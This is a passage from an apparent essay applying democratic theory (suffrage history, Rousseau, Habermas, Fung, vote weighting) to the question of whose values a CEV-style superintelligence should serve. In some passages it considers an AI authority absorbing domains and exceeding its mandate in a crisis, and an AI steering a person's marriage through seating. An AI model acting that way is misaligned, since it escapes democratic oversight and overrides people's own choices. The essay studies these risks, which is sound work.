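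Swiss men admitted women to federal elections in 1971, but the cantons could still exclude women from their own elections. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, where citizens vote by raising their hands at an open-air assembly, the men voted to keep women out as late as April 1990. That November, the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the canton had to admit them. The court relied on an article guaranteeing equal rights for men and women, which Swiss voters had added to the federal constitution in 1981. Women voted in that referendum, so they helped make the rule that later gave women the vote in Appenzell Innerrhoden.

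### What leverage would outsiders keep?

Most of the excluded people who won the vote had something that insiders wanted or feared. A superintelligence that served only the people in its extrapolation base could remove most of this leverage, though this is an inference, since the studies do not discuss AI.

| What helped excluded people | Why insiders responded | After a superintelligence serves the insiders |
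|---|---|---|
| Riots | They feared for their property or their lives | It could protect both |
| Strikes | They needed workers | It could do the work |
| Military service | They needed soldiers | It could fight for them |
| Epidemics | Disease spread to them too | It could keep them healthy separately |
| Competition between parties | Politicians wanted more votes | It would not have to win elections |
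| Courts | Governments obeyed the judges | It would obey only if its builders had arranged this |
| Allies among the voters | Some voters thought exclusion was wrong | Some people in the base might still think so |

Before 1832, people without the vote could make voters afraid to oppose reform, for example by burning haystacks. People outside the base of an AI might not be able to pressure it in this way, because it might simply put out the fires. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this is the case in which *q* is zero. The poor can never revolt, so the rich neither pay them nor give them the vote, and each poor person stays at 100.

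Lizzeri and Persico's mechanism would not work under CEV either. It depends on politicians who buy the votes of a few insiders at the expense of the rest, and CEV has no politicians. A superintelligence that acted on what people's volitions had in common could build the sewer without any new members. Because the AI would serve the insiders so well, they would lose a selfish reason to admit others.

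Outsiders would have more leverage if the AI were weaker, or if several AIs served different groups. A group with its own AI could defend itself and might have something to trade. People outside the base also have leverage while the system is still being built. A company that wants to build a superintelligence needs engineers, chip makers, power companies and a government that will let it continue, and any of them could refuse to cooperate unless the company agreed to a wider base.

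The outsiders should then be careful about what they accept. The builders might offer them a share of the wealth, or promise to add them to the base once the system was running. These offers resemble payments in a dangerous year, because the builders would have less reason to keep their word once they no longer needed anyone's help. Being in the base from the start is more like having the vote, because the AI would take account of the outsiders' wishes when it decided what to do next. The comparison is imperfect, since insiders can take away even a vote, as happened in France.

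Bargaining would not help everyone. The Swing rioters frightened voters into a reform that benefited other people, and a deal over an AI might work the same way. A government that controlled the supply of chips could win places for its own citizens, who might then see no need to admit anyone else. People in poor countries supply less of what AI companies need, and young children and uncontacted tribes supply none of it. These groups would depend almost entirely on allies.

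Someone who trusts extrapolation could reply that allies would be enough. Existing voters in Britain knew little about the people they excluded and often misunderstood their own motives. If they had known more and thought more clearly, perhaps they would have admitted everyone in 1832 without riots. On this view, excluded people needed leverage because insiders were ignorant and prejudiced, which extrapolation is supposed to correct. The Swiss referendums give this view some support, since the share of men in favor doubled in twelve years, and an AI might work out such a change in seconds.

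But the Swiss men decided the question while women were campaigning, other countries were watching, and political parties knew that women would soon be voting in more cantons. We can't tell how many men changed their minds on principle and how many thought that resistance had become embarrassing or pointless. The men had also grown up with mothers and sisters, yet they ran the federal state without women's votes from 1848 until 1971. The members of an extrapolation base might never have met the people it excludes.

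The Appenzell men's vote is harder to explain as a mistake. By 1990 they had seen women vote in federal elections for 19 years without any disaster, and they had heard every argument for equality many times. Most of those at the assembly still voted no. Perhaps they would have changed their minds if they had understood themselves better, and the AI would discover this. But they may also have understood the question fully and wanted to keep the assembly for themselves, in which case extrapolating their values would have led to the same result.

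## Can membership be revised by the members themselves?

After the court's ruling, women in Appenzell Innerrhoden joined the assembly that had voted to keep them out. They could then vote on the canton's laws, including any future law about who may vote. If members keep revising who belongs, perhaps they can correct exclusions made at the founding, so nobody has to find the perfect electorate at the start.

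### Rousseau's paradox of founding

This hope responds to an old puzzle about how a people can begin. Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that good laws need citizens who can see past their own interests, but that people mostly learn to do this by living under good laws. A new people has not lived under good laws, so it seems unable to make them. As he put it, "the effect would have to become the cause". The political theorist Bonnie Honig, in *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007), describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem about good people and good law.

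Whelan's regress arises because nobody has authorized the first electorate. Rousseau's puzzle would remain even if everyone agreed on who the members were, because those members might not be fit to make the decision.

Rousseau proposed that a lawgiver draft the people's laws. The ideal lawgiver would be a "superior intelligence" that understood every human passion and felt none of them, and he thought it would take gods to do the job well. Because a lawgiver could easily become a tyrant, Rousseau gave him no power to enact anything. The people had to accept or reject the laws in a free vote. His examples were Lycurgus, who gave up his throne before he gave laws to Sparta, and the many Greek towns that asked foreigners to write theirs.

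But the lawgiver can't force people to accept his laws, and he can't persuade them if they don't yet understand his reasons. Rousseau thought this was why founders had so often claimed to speak for the gods. In *Emergency Politics*, Honig (2009) points out that the people then have to tell a real lawgiver from a charlatan, which takes the judgment his laws were meant to give them. Rousseau took the long survival of Jewish and Islamic law as proof that great men had founded them. Honig replies that laws can also last through luck or force. An extrapolation base could similarly last for centuries just because it was self-endorsing.

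Neither writer discusses AI, but CEV can be read as an attempt to make the effect become the cause. The AI would work out what people would want if they had learned more and grown up further together, and act on those wishes now. If this worked, it would solve the problem of ability but not the problem of authority, because the programmers would have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate before the AI could start. That would put them in the lawgiver's position, and the rest of us would have to judge them with the knowledge and values we have now.

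### A founding that never finishes

Several theorists have given up looking for a founding that was legitimate from the start. In a 2001 essay, Habermas accepted that a founding assembly faces the same regress as Whelan's first electorate. He proposed treating a constitution as a project that each generation continues and corrects. In the United States, for example, the founders spoke of equal rights but kept slaves and gave women no vote. Later generations used the founders' own principles against these exclusions, as in the constitutional amendments of 1870 and 1920.

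This requires later citizens to see themselves as part of the same project as the founders. Habermas hoped "constitutional patriotism" would lead them to do so. *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, explains this as an allegiance to shared democratic principles and procedures rather than to a common ancestry or culture. Newcomers can share it without having ancestors in the country.

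Seyla Benhabib describes such corrections as happening through *democratic iterations*, repeated public arguments in which people invoke a universal principle and change its meaning as they apply it. In one of her cases, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein gave some resident foreigners a vote in local elections in 1989. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down the next year, ruling that only German citizens belonged to the people who exercise state power. The argument continued, and from 2000 a new law gave citizenship at birth to many children of foreign residents. It helped that outsiders could speak, march and go to court, but the parliament that changed the law answered to voters who were already citizens.

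The Swedish political theorist Sofia Näsström thinks that no people can fully justify its own membership, so anyone can challenge it. She welcomes this gap between a people and its justification, and calls it productive because it keeps generating such challenges. Paulina Ochoa Espejo goes further and regards a people as a process rather than a fixed set of individuals. The process is a series of events in which people create, use and change shared institutions. It can be under way without being complete, so on this view a people can govern itself even though its membership is never settled.

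These accounts make the first electorate less important, since it doesn't have to be right. They are less helpful for deciding today whose votes to count. A process has particular participants at any time, and a challenge from outside succeeds only if someone with power responds to it.

Honig doubts that time can solve the problem. New citizens are born, immigrate and grow up every day, and existing citizens disagree about what their country stands for. Institutions have to keep forming these people into the citizens who are supposed to authorize the institutions, so Rousseau's circle continues long after the founding. She argues that Habermas and Benhabib make the problem look soluble by placing the conflict in the present and its solution in the future, when they hope a settlement will leave nobody out.

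Her doubt also applies to the claim that a later correction can make an earlier exclusion legitimate. A woman who died in Appenzell in 1985 lived her whole life under cantonal laws she could not vote on, and the 1990 ruling did nothing for her. The process formed and admitted the people who now call the change progress, so their approval is partly a product of it. Habermas could fairly reply that he only needs the correction to make the *present* constitution more legitimate, but the earlier exclusion would still be as wrong as it was.

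The reply would be less reassuring for a superintelligence. Most people excluded by a state usually survive and can be admitted later, but a superintelligence could do something irreversible to outsiders before the members considered including them.

### Five groups in a line

For an AI, a continuing founding means starting with a group of people whose idealized values the AI serves and a rule for admitting new members. Neither Habermas nor the other theorists propose such a rule, and the following example of what one might do is invented.

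Suppose humanity consists of five groups of equal size, numbered 1 to 5 and arranged in a line so that groups with similar values are close together. Each group has one vote and would admit any group up to two places away. In each round, the members decide on all the outsiders at the same time.

If the base starts with group 1 alone, group 1 admits groups 2 and 3. In the next round, groups 2 and 3 approve of group 4, but group 1 does not. If the rule requires unanimity, the base stops at these three groups. If it requires more than half the votes, group 4 gets in by two votes to one. Group 5 then has the support of groups 3 and 4, exactly half of the four members, so it gets in only if half is enough.

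The same method gives the result for every starting group.

| Starting group | Unanimity | More than half | At least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | All five |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | All five |
| 3 | All five | All five | All five |
| 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | All five |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 5 | All five |

Group 3 admits everyone at once under every rule, because nobody is more than two places away from it. The people and their opinions are the same throughout the table, so only the starting group and the threshold affect the result. Group 5's membership depends on a choice that somebody made before group 5 had any say. The lowest threshold removes the influence of the starting group here, but the builders would have to choose that threshold, and a base that started with group 1 might not want it.

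The order in which candidates are considered also matters. Suppose the base starts with group 3, and its members consider one candidate at a time, beginning with group 5. Once group 5 is in, it can veto groups 1 and 2 under unanimity, so the base stops growing at groups 3 to 5. If the rule requires more than half, the base stops at groups 2 to 5. Judging all the candidates together admitted all five groups under both rules. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide who gets in, even if the members vote sincerely and count the votes correctly.

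Benhabib and Näsström could object that the example leaves out how arguments and experience change people, which is the part they care about. If living together led each group to accept others up to three places away, a base that started with group 1 would grow to include group 4 under unanimity, and everyone under majority rule. Extrapolation might have a similar effect without the wait. But people can also become less tolerant, which matters once members can remove one another.

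### How CEV would change its base

Yudkowsky's proposal lets a supermajority add people, possibly including Leo Szilard, and has a separate way of removing parts of people. Arbital doesn't specify the size of the supermajority. If it were two-thirds, a base that started with group 1 would stop expanding at group 4, because group 5 would get only half the votes.

Removal would happen before the AI acted, through the veto that protects artificial people from a selfish 90% of humanity. If the extrapolated versions of the project's contributors use this veto, the AI switches to a fallback that leaves out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.

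The contributors are supposed to reject a result only if it is too horrible to allow, so the AI deletes any thought they have that the fallback, or another attempt after a shutdown, would suit them better. It also deletes any worry other people have about the check. Otherwise, people might tone down their wishes to get past the contributors, who would then influence the outcome without rejecting anything.

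This protects the first result from the contributors, but it has a drawback that the entry does not discuss. In ordinary politics, people often behave better because they fear losing their place. Some of the selfish 90% might accept a ban on slavery if they knew they would lose their influence by insisting on slaves. The AI would remove that thought, and then exclude them for refusing a compromise they might otherwise have accepted.

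The check improves on letting the actual programmers look at the result. In Yudkowsky's example, ancient Greeks would be tempted to override a future with no glorious deaths in battle, but extrapolated Greeks might have outgrown this preference and let the result stand. He also considers having one person look at the result and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. That would stop the programmers from learning enough to adjust the AI in their own favor, but it relies on one person's unextrapolated judgment.

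Rousseau would have disliked the contributor check because he wanted the people who drafted the laws to have no power to pass them. He gave that power to everyone who would live under the laws. Yudkowsky's contributors write the procedure and then vote on its result, and no other group has a veto.

If the check works, it also weakens Yudkowsky's worry that including other mammals by mistake might be hard to undo. The AI could extrapolate the values of all mammals first, let the contributors reject the result, and then try again with only humans. He considers this option but relies on the point that other mammals can't oppose the project. So his answer depends mostly on who can stop the project and very little on the risk of a permanent mistake.

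### Do objections to removal defeat themselves?

Yudkowsky thinks people cannot consistently complain about the fallback. He imagines Alice, who has contributed nothing to the project, demanding that the AI include the part of her that would act against everyone else if it had the power. He argues that if acting unilaterally is acceptable, the contributors can unilaterally remove that part, and if it is unacceptable, Alice has no business defending it. He also says the AI would try including her fully first and use the fallback only if the result was bad enough.

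This is a good answer to that part of Alice, but other people can object on her behalf. Bob might never act unilaterally himself but still think no one should lose influence over the future because of what they would do with powers they have never had. His position is consistent. Many people who would never vote for an antidemocratic party oppose banning such parties, and many law-abiding citizens think prisoners should be allowed to vote.

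Alice can also reply that she has not acted against anybody, and that the contributors are removing part of her because of what she *would* do. They already have the unchecked power that she has only in the test. Yudkowsky can say that they used it to extrapolate everyone, which is more than she would have done. That is a real difference, but they also kept a veto.

A harder problem is that the test depends on whether someone would care about "others", and somebody has to decide who the others are. Suppose Carol would use unchecked power to extrapolate every human being but would ignore chimpanzees. She passes if "others" means humans, but fails if it means every creature with a volition. Under the broader meaning, a contributor who left mammals out of the base would also fail. In Yudkowsky's example, the selfish 90% look after one another and mistreat artificial people, so they fail only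 if artificial people count as others, even though artificial people have no weight in the base. The argument therefore relies on a view about who counts that it cannot supply.

In that example, if 90% of eight billion people were selfish at the core, the fallback could discard much of the influence of 7.2 billion people. They would be better off than people outside a base of Nobel laureates, because everything left in the base would care about others to some extent, but they would have to rely on that concern.

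Changing how people's volitions are combined can limit the damage some of them could do without removing them. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a danger in one method, in which the members bargain and, if they can't agree, a randomly chosen member dictates the outcome. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the best outcome is worth 1 to the others, then when bargaining fails they have at best a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −100, which averages out at −0.01. They would be better off accepting an outcome worth 0, so the 1% can demand everything. Yudkowsky rejects the random dictator as a starting point for bargaining, which would keep the 1% in the base but remove their threat.

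### What would stop the base from shrinking?

Members who can revise a base can also expel people from it, as French legislators did to many new voters in 1850. Suppose all five groups are in the base, but each has become less tolerant and now wants to keep only itself and the groups next to it. If a majority can remove a group, groups 1 and 5 each lose by three votes to two. Groups 2 to 4 then form a stable base, in which group 1 would get only one vote out of three if it asked to come back.

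A rule that members can be added but never removed would prevent this. It would also make members more cautious about admitting anyone, and make a mistaken admission permanent. Requiring a two-thirds vote for removal is more flexible, and would protect groups 1 and 5, since only 60% want to remove each of them. But if a simple majority could change the two-thirds rule, groups 2, 3 and 4 could lower the threshold. Each of them wants to remove group 1, group 5 or both, and all three would remain members afterwards.

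The builders could prevent that by *entrenching* the rule, or putting it beyond the members' power to change. They might entrench a minimum guarantee, such as an equal weight for every person alive. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, however large the majority. A council of 65 voting delegates adopted this provision in 1949, and state parliaments approved the constitution without a referendum.

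Thomas Jefferson asked whether the dead should have rights over the living, and Thomas Paine called government from beyond the grave the "most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". In a passage Honig quotes, Noah Webster argued that his generation had no more authority over future Americans than over a nation in Asia. Honig observes that such complaints suggest the founding generation itself was free. But many Americans of that generation, including slaves and women, had no say in the constitution either. An entrenched floor would therefore need a justification from the day the AI started, not just after its builders had died.

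The usual defense of entrenchment also works less well for an AI. Honig cites Stephen Holmes's comparison of a constitution to Peter sober restraining Peter drunk. But CEV is supposed to act on what people would want if they were as well informed and clear-headed as possible. If the extrapolation succeeded, a floor would let Peter drunk restrain Peter sober. Builders would have reason to include one if they thought the extrapolation might go wrong, or some people would remain selfish however clearly they thought. Both are serious possibilities, and Yudkowsky assumes them in his own safeguards. A floor would at least limit the harm to the people it protected.

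However, a floor on membership brings back the founding choice, because someone has to decide whom it protects. If it covers people alive when the AI starts, someone born 300 years later has no guaranteed place. If it covers everyone alive at any time, members could gain influence by having more children, and the owners of AI systems could gain far more by making copies, if the copies counted as people. A floor that covers only humans would let the human members decide whether to admit chimpanzees, while one that covers every creature with a volition would prevent them from ever removing chimpanzees.

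## Should different decisions have different members?

A base might not need the same members for every decision. Chimpanzees could count when the AI decides what to do with a forest, but not when it schedules Stockholm's buses. Democracies already divide decisions in a similar way. A Swedish citizen in Stockholm votes for a city council, a regional council, a national parliament and the European Parliament, each elected by a different set of people.

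### Nested and functional demoi

These four electorates are nested. The usual rule for dividing work among such bodies is *subsidiarity*. *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) explains that under this rule, local bodies should decide for themselves, and central authorities should do only what local ones cannot. The idea has roots in Catholic social teaching and is now a general principle of European Union law. Arrhenius sees one popular version of subsidiarity as approximating the all-affected principle, because that version gives each type of issue to the body whose members best match the people the issue relevantly affects.

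Lagerspetz points out that even supporters of a world government would give it only a few global issues and leave the rest to smaller units, so they would still need a rule for drawing boundaries.

Subsidiarity and the all-affected principle can conflict, though. Sweden could run the Barsebäck nuclear plant by itself, so subsidiarity gave no obvious reason to involve Denmark, even though the plant put Danes at risk. Nested bodies also suit such cases poorly. The smallest elected legislature covering both Malmö and Copenhagen is the European Parliament, and most of its voters live too far away to have much at stake in the plant.

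A *functional demos* is formed for one kind of issue, and its members may differ from those who decide other issues. People on both sides of the strait could have formed one to oversee Barsebäck while remaining Swedes and Danes for everything else. *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999), by the Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger, proposed a system of such bodies, called functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions. Each would perform one task, such as running schools or supplying water, over whatever area suited the task, and would tax its members to pay for it. They would compete because towns, and sometimes individuals, could leave one and join another. Some Swiss school districts already work a little like this, with their own boards and taxes.

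Competition between jurisdictions helps people who can switch, but someone living downwind of a power plant can't get cleaner air by joining another jurisdiction. Rich people might also leave any jurisdiction that taxed them to help the poor. Frey and Eichenberger accepted that membership might have to be compulsory for some tasks, such as schooling, and someone would then have to decide who must belong.

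The American philosopher James Bohman is more concerned with preventing domination than with efficiency. In *Democracy across Borders* (2007), he rejects the ideal of a single demos that writes all the laws its members live under. Many authorities now have power over each of us, so he wants many overlapping *demoi*, none sovereign over the rest. Each person should at least be able to start a public deliberation about the rules in any of them. That is less than a vote, but it would let outsiders put their exclusion on the agenda.

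### The objection to floating demoi

Whelan and Song objected that a demos chosen by its stake in a decision would change with every decision. Some critics go further and argue that these "floating" demoi would make self-rule impossible. If every law had its own demos, you would share a different set of rights and duties with each person you met. Before selling a car to your neighbor, you would have to find out which demoi you both belonged to. Each law might also need its own police, because a single force would have to apply different laws to different people, and it would be unclear which electorate it answered to.

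This assumes that a law applies to exactly the people who vote on it, but the two groups can differ. If Danes had voted on safety rules for Barsebäck, the rules could still have applied only to the plant's operators, and Swedish inspectors could have enforced them. A country can keep one legal code for everyone in its territory while letting different people vote on different parts of it.

The objection is stronger when decisions depend on one another. Suppose parents vote to spend 60 on schools, patients vote to spend 70 on hospitals, and taxpayers vote to raise 100. Each group has followed its own procedure, but spending exceeds revenue by 30. Whoever makes the cuts will have more power than any of the three groups. Frey and Eichenberger would make the parents raise the 60 themselves, which balances the budget. But then there is no assembly where someone can propose closing a school instead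 of a hospital.

In *The Principle of Affected Interests*, Fung (2013) answers Whelan's complaint about changing electorates with "Guilty as charged." He points out that many people already take part in school councils, unions and local boards as well as national elections. He also makes membership more stable by attaching it to organizations instead of single decisions. On his version of the principle, you should be able to influence an organization if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect your important interests. A school board in Sacramento would therefore not need a new electorate each time it chose a textbook, and people in Massachusetts would not need a say in those choices.

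Fung prefers this to a world government partly because of a trade-off that Robert Dahl described. In a small community, a citizen can take a large part in decisions that don't matter much. A large community can deal with more important matters, but each citizen has little influence over it. Belonging to several communities of different sizes would give a citizen some of both advantages.

However, people may accept this principle without acting on it. Fung cites a study in which leaders of international aid organizations said they should answer to, among others, the people their programs were meant to help. When asked whom they actually answered to, they named mainly their donors and board members.

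Fung's boundaries also have to move when circumstances change. He imagines two neighboring towns that govern themselves separately without affecting each other. If one starts building power plants that send toxins into the other, people in the second town gain a claim to influence the first. Suppose a plant brings 3 units of benefit to the town that builds it and does 5 units of harm to the other town. If the towns decide separately, each builds a plant and each ends up 2 units worse off than if neither had. If they had to choose between two plants and none, everyone would choose none.

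But Fung's version requires the towns to share decisions only once one regularly or deeply affects the other, and by then the plants may be running. He accepts that organizations will sometimes affect people who cannot influence them, and treats these periods as times for reform. That might be enough for a power plant, which a later vote can close, but it offers little protection against irreversible decisions.

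### What happens when unaffected people vote?

We could avoid changing the membership by letting everyone vote on everything. This would lead to *over-inclusion*, giving influence to people who have nothing relevant at stake. Goodin argued in 2007 that this does no harm. As Lagerspetz summarizes the argument, people who vote only on their interests will vote at random when they have none at stake, so their votes will cancel out and the affected people will determine the result.

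Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 affected people voting in the same election as a million unaffected ones. If the 1,000 all vote the same way, they give their side a lead of 1,000. If each of the million others votes by tossing a coin, the margin among them averages zero, with a standard deviation of √1,000,000, or 1,000 votes. The affected people lose when that margin goes against them by more than 1,000, which happens about 16% of the time.

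| Votes of the 1,000 affected people | Votes of the million others | Chance that the affected majority loses |
|---|---|---|
| All for the same option | At random | 16% |
| 600 to 400 | At random | 42% |
| All for the same option | Leaning 50.05% to 49.95% against them | 50% |
| All for the same option | Leaning 50.1% to 49.9% against them | 84% |

A lean of 50.05% to 49.95% is too small for most opinion polls to detect, but it eliminates the lead. The affected people also often lose if they disagree among themselves, even when nobody else is biased.

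Lagerspetz expects that people with no stake at all in a decision would not vote. Those who did vote would often be acting on trivial or mistaken interests, or on old prejudices. He adds that if Goodin were right, a large country could annex a small one without harming the small country's people, provided they had equal votes. Demands for regional autonomy would then be pointless. Goodin could reply that anyone who leans one way must have some interest in the decision. But we would then need to know whether that sort of interest entitles a person to vote, and we can't determine that from whether people's votes are random.

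Ordinary democracies over-include people, as Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle Adieu*. A citizen has one vote on every law, whether it affects her a lot or a little. This often works tolerably well because different people have the most at stake at different times. A voter without children may have little at stake in schools this year but a lot in pensions later. But this doesn't help a small group that is always outvoted on the matters it cares about most.

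### Weighting votes by stakes

We could give the votes of people who have little at stake less weight instead of excluding those people. Suppose one person gains 10 from option 1, while two others gain 4 each from option 2. With equal votes, option 2 wins 2 to 1. If we weight each vote by the voter's stake, option 1 wins 10 to 8.

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. They think the usual argument for one person, one vote assumes that everyone has about the same at stake. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes allow people who are barely affected to outvote those with the most to lose.

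In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighting votes separately for each decision, in proportion to how much it affects each voter. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three fail 2 to 1, whereas with proportional weights all three pass and each person gets her way on the matter that affects her most. The three could get the same result with equal votes by promising to support one another's proposals, but they would have to negotiate and keep their promises.

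If there are two options and everyone votes for the one that benefits her more, the option with the larger total gain always wins under proportional weights. A utilitarian would choose the same option, although Angell and Huseby base their view on personal autonomy and deny that they want to maximize anything. Their weights still let many people with small stakes outvote one person with a large stake. If a road is worth 1 each to a million people and destroys a home worth 10,000 to its owner, the road wins by 100 to 1. To protect people in the most serious cases, Angell and Huseby rely on a separate principle of equal moral worth, which forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others.

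We also need a way to measure stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would use a theory of social justice and give more weight to people who have less than justice requires. Angell and Huseby object that this would build a disputed theory of justice into the voting rule before anyone had voted on it. The rule might also produce less justice by its own standard, since poor voters could elect a president whose policies made them poorer, and would then get even more weight at the next election.

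Their own proposal raises the worry that a billionaire would gain voting power with every investment. They reply that other people also have interests in what she builds, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. The second reply looks a lot like Brighouse and Fleurbaey's priority for the worse off, and people could dispute it for similar reasons.

In 2014, Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed giving each person the same total amount of voting power, to divide among all the decisions that affect her. Someone with property in Australia and the United States would cast part of a vote in each. Under this *equal quantum* rule, the result of the earlier example depends on what else the three people have at stake. If they have nothing else to vote on, each casts a whole vote and option 2 wins by 2 to 1. But suppose the two who prefer option 2 also have 6 units each at stake elsewhere.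 If they divide their votes in proportion to their stakes, each casts only 0.4 of a vote here, and option 1 wins by 1 to 0.8.

No official has to measure anyone's stakes under this rule, because people decide for themselves where to use their votes. Angell and Huseby grant that this could be practical, but they object that Goodin and Tanasoca present the rule as an ideal, and they think it equalizes the wrong thing. Goodin and Tanasoca count a vote in a powerful country as more power over the world. In one example, Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and both fall in love with Australians and come to care about Australia's border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert's vote in Australia would have to count for less than Brita's, though he has just as much at stake there. This is a good objection to measuring people's power over the world, but not to letting people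 divide a vote among the things they care about.

### Decisions that belong to one person

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing marriage to the same woman. Her choice will affect all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Weighting the votes by how much each person has at stake would not solve the problem. Suppose she would rather stay single, which is worth 10 to her, but marrying one of the men, Tom, is worth 6 to him and 5 to his mother. The weighted vote would then favor the marriage by 11 to 10.

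Arrhenius replies that influence need not mean a vote. He thinks the woman should have a veto because choosing whom to marry is a vital interest. Her suitors may try to persuade her with flowers and poems, and she may ignore them or tell them to stop. The philosopher Lars Bergström worried that the all-affected principle would leave individuals free to make only trivial decisions. Arrhenius answers him in the same way, arguing that individual freedom is itself a basic interest, so people should sometimes be dictators over their own affairs. Fung avoids the case by applying the principle only to organizations.

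The reply saves the principle, but makes it depend mostly on a theory of which interests matter. If influence can be anything from a poem to a veto, we can't tell how much each person should have just by learning that a choice affects her. Arrhenius also doesn't think that the person who acts should always get the veto. In another of Nozick's examples, a moose called Thidwick wants to cross a lake to find more food, but other animals live in his antlers. If those animals could think for themselves and the crossing would kill them, Arrhenius would consider giving them a veto.

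The suitors want something for themselves, while a *nosy preference* is about how other people live their own lives. Arrhenius gives the example of a man whose neighbor's taste in lewd books disgusts him so much that it seriously damages his well-being. He still shouldn't have any power over what the neighbor reads, so the influence people deserve over a decision can't be measured by how much it affects their well-being.

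Nosy preferences cause trouble even when everyone controls their own affairs. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in 1970 with a story about two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

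| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather leave the book unread than read it, Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, and each should decide for himself. So Lewd reads it. But both men would prefer that Prude read it instead. An AI that acted on whatever everyone agreed on would therefore give the book to Prude, who would not choose to read it if the choice were his alone.

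The conflict disappears if we ignore what each man wants the other to read. But then we need to know which preferences are nosy. Lagerspetz says a definition of harm should exclude a fundamentalist's distress about his neighbors' gay relationships, but should not replace people's own views of what is good for them with a theorist's. Some cases also depend on whose interests count. If a village holds a bullfight, an outsider's wish to stop it might seem nosy, but only if we have already decided that the bull's interests don't matter.

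### Could an AI have a different base for each decision?

Some writers on present-day AI already favor something like functional demoi. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that a community could decide how video games portray it by guiding the AI models that play the characters, without waiting for a global consensus. It also says that communities that advocate violence should arguably not get this platform, so someone outside a community would still have to set limits.

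*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) borrows the idea of *polycentric governance* from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, in which many overlapping groups each have partial authority and together cover everything that needs governing. App developers and communities would shape how an AI behaves in their own settings, while other decisions would be made at other levels. *Positive Alignment* similarly contrasts centralized alignment with a system that has several underlying models, which communities adapt to their own needs. These proposals suit chatbots and game characters, because one community's choice usually leaves the others free to make their own.

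None of the democratic theorists discusses an extrapolation base, so applying their proposals to one is an inference. A superintelligence could keep track of a separate base for every decision more easily than a state could organize separate electorates. It could also tell people which rules applied to a particular transaction, such as selling a car.

Separate bases could still help under CEV. The AI could record indifference as zero and wouldn't have to guess from a coin toss, which would remove the random noise but not the nosy preferences. Suppose a decision is worth 100 each to 1,000 people, and 1% of the world's eight billion people would slightly prefer that the 1,000 not get their way. Even if that preference is worth only 0.01 to each of those 80 million people, they win by 800,000 to 100,000. Extrapolation would remove some nosy preferences, such as the campaign against green shoes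 in Arbital's example, but perhaps not all. Limiting the base to the 1,000 would protect them from any that remained.

However, someone would have to sort decisions into domains before the AI consulted any base. A decision about a bullfight could belong to the village that holds it, to everyone who cares about animals, or to a base that includes the bull, and each choice might produce a different answer. If the AI did the sorting, it would be choosing whom to answer to.

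Even a good initial division might not last. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers an AI authority that is far more capable than the governments below it. Legislatures that saw it handle one domain well might rationally give it others. Each transfer could be democratic, even if together they left local government with little to do. In a crisis, the AI might exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards because the intervention had worked. The paper's remedies include a constitution that is hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance, and an independent judge of the boundaries. It would be hard for the judge to stay independent of a superintelligence, because the judge might have to rely on the AI to explain what its actions would affect.

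Spillovers are a more basic problem. Suppose one AI runs the two towns with the power plants, using a separate base for each town. It knows that each plant causes the other town a loss of 5. If it ignores this loss because the other town is outside the relevant base, it will build both plants and leave everyone worse off. If it counts the loss, it has to weigh one town's wishes against the other's, and it needs a base containing both towns to determine how.

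The same thing would happen in most domains. Two decisions are separable if the best choice in one doesn't depend on what happens in the other. But a superintelligence that ran hospitals, farms and factories would use the same energy, land and computers for all of them, so giving more to one would leave less for the others, as with the parents and patients who voted to spend more than the taxpayers had raised. If the AI optimized everything together, it would in effect be making one large decision. It could keep many separate bases, but it would also need a rule for resolving conflicts among them, and that rule would matter more than most of the bases.

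Even the most personal decisions might not stay separate from other decisions. Suppose the AI can foresee that if it seats the woman in Nozick's example next to Tom at dinner, she will fall in love and marry him. By planning the seating, it would be deciding whom she marries. Making her the only member of the base for the marriage decision would not help if a different base controlled the seating plan. To leave the choice to her, the builders would have to limit how the AI could influence her, as well as decide whose wishes it followed.

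The builders could make some decisions separable. They could give each domain a fixed share of resources and forbid the AI to harm the others while serving it, much as Frey and Eichenberger would make each jurisdiction raise its own taxes. A village could then run its festivals without asking the rest of the world. But everyone has a stake in how large the shares are and what counts as harm, so those decisions would still need a base that includes everyone.

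Separate bases work better for an AI that can do only one thing. If it can only schedule Stockholm's buses, its base could be the city's residents and commuters, and the city's budget would limit what it could take from anyone else. If the city later let it also manage the whole region's electricity supply, the buses would compete for power with hospitals and homes, and people who never took a bus would have a stake in the timetable.

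## How does being counted in an AI's target differ from having a vote?

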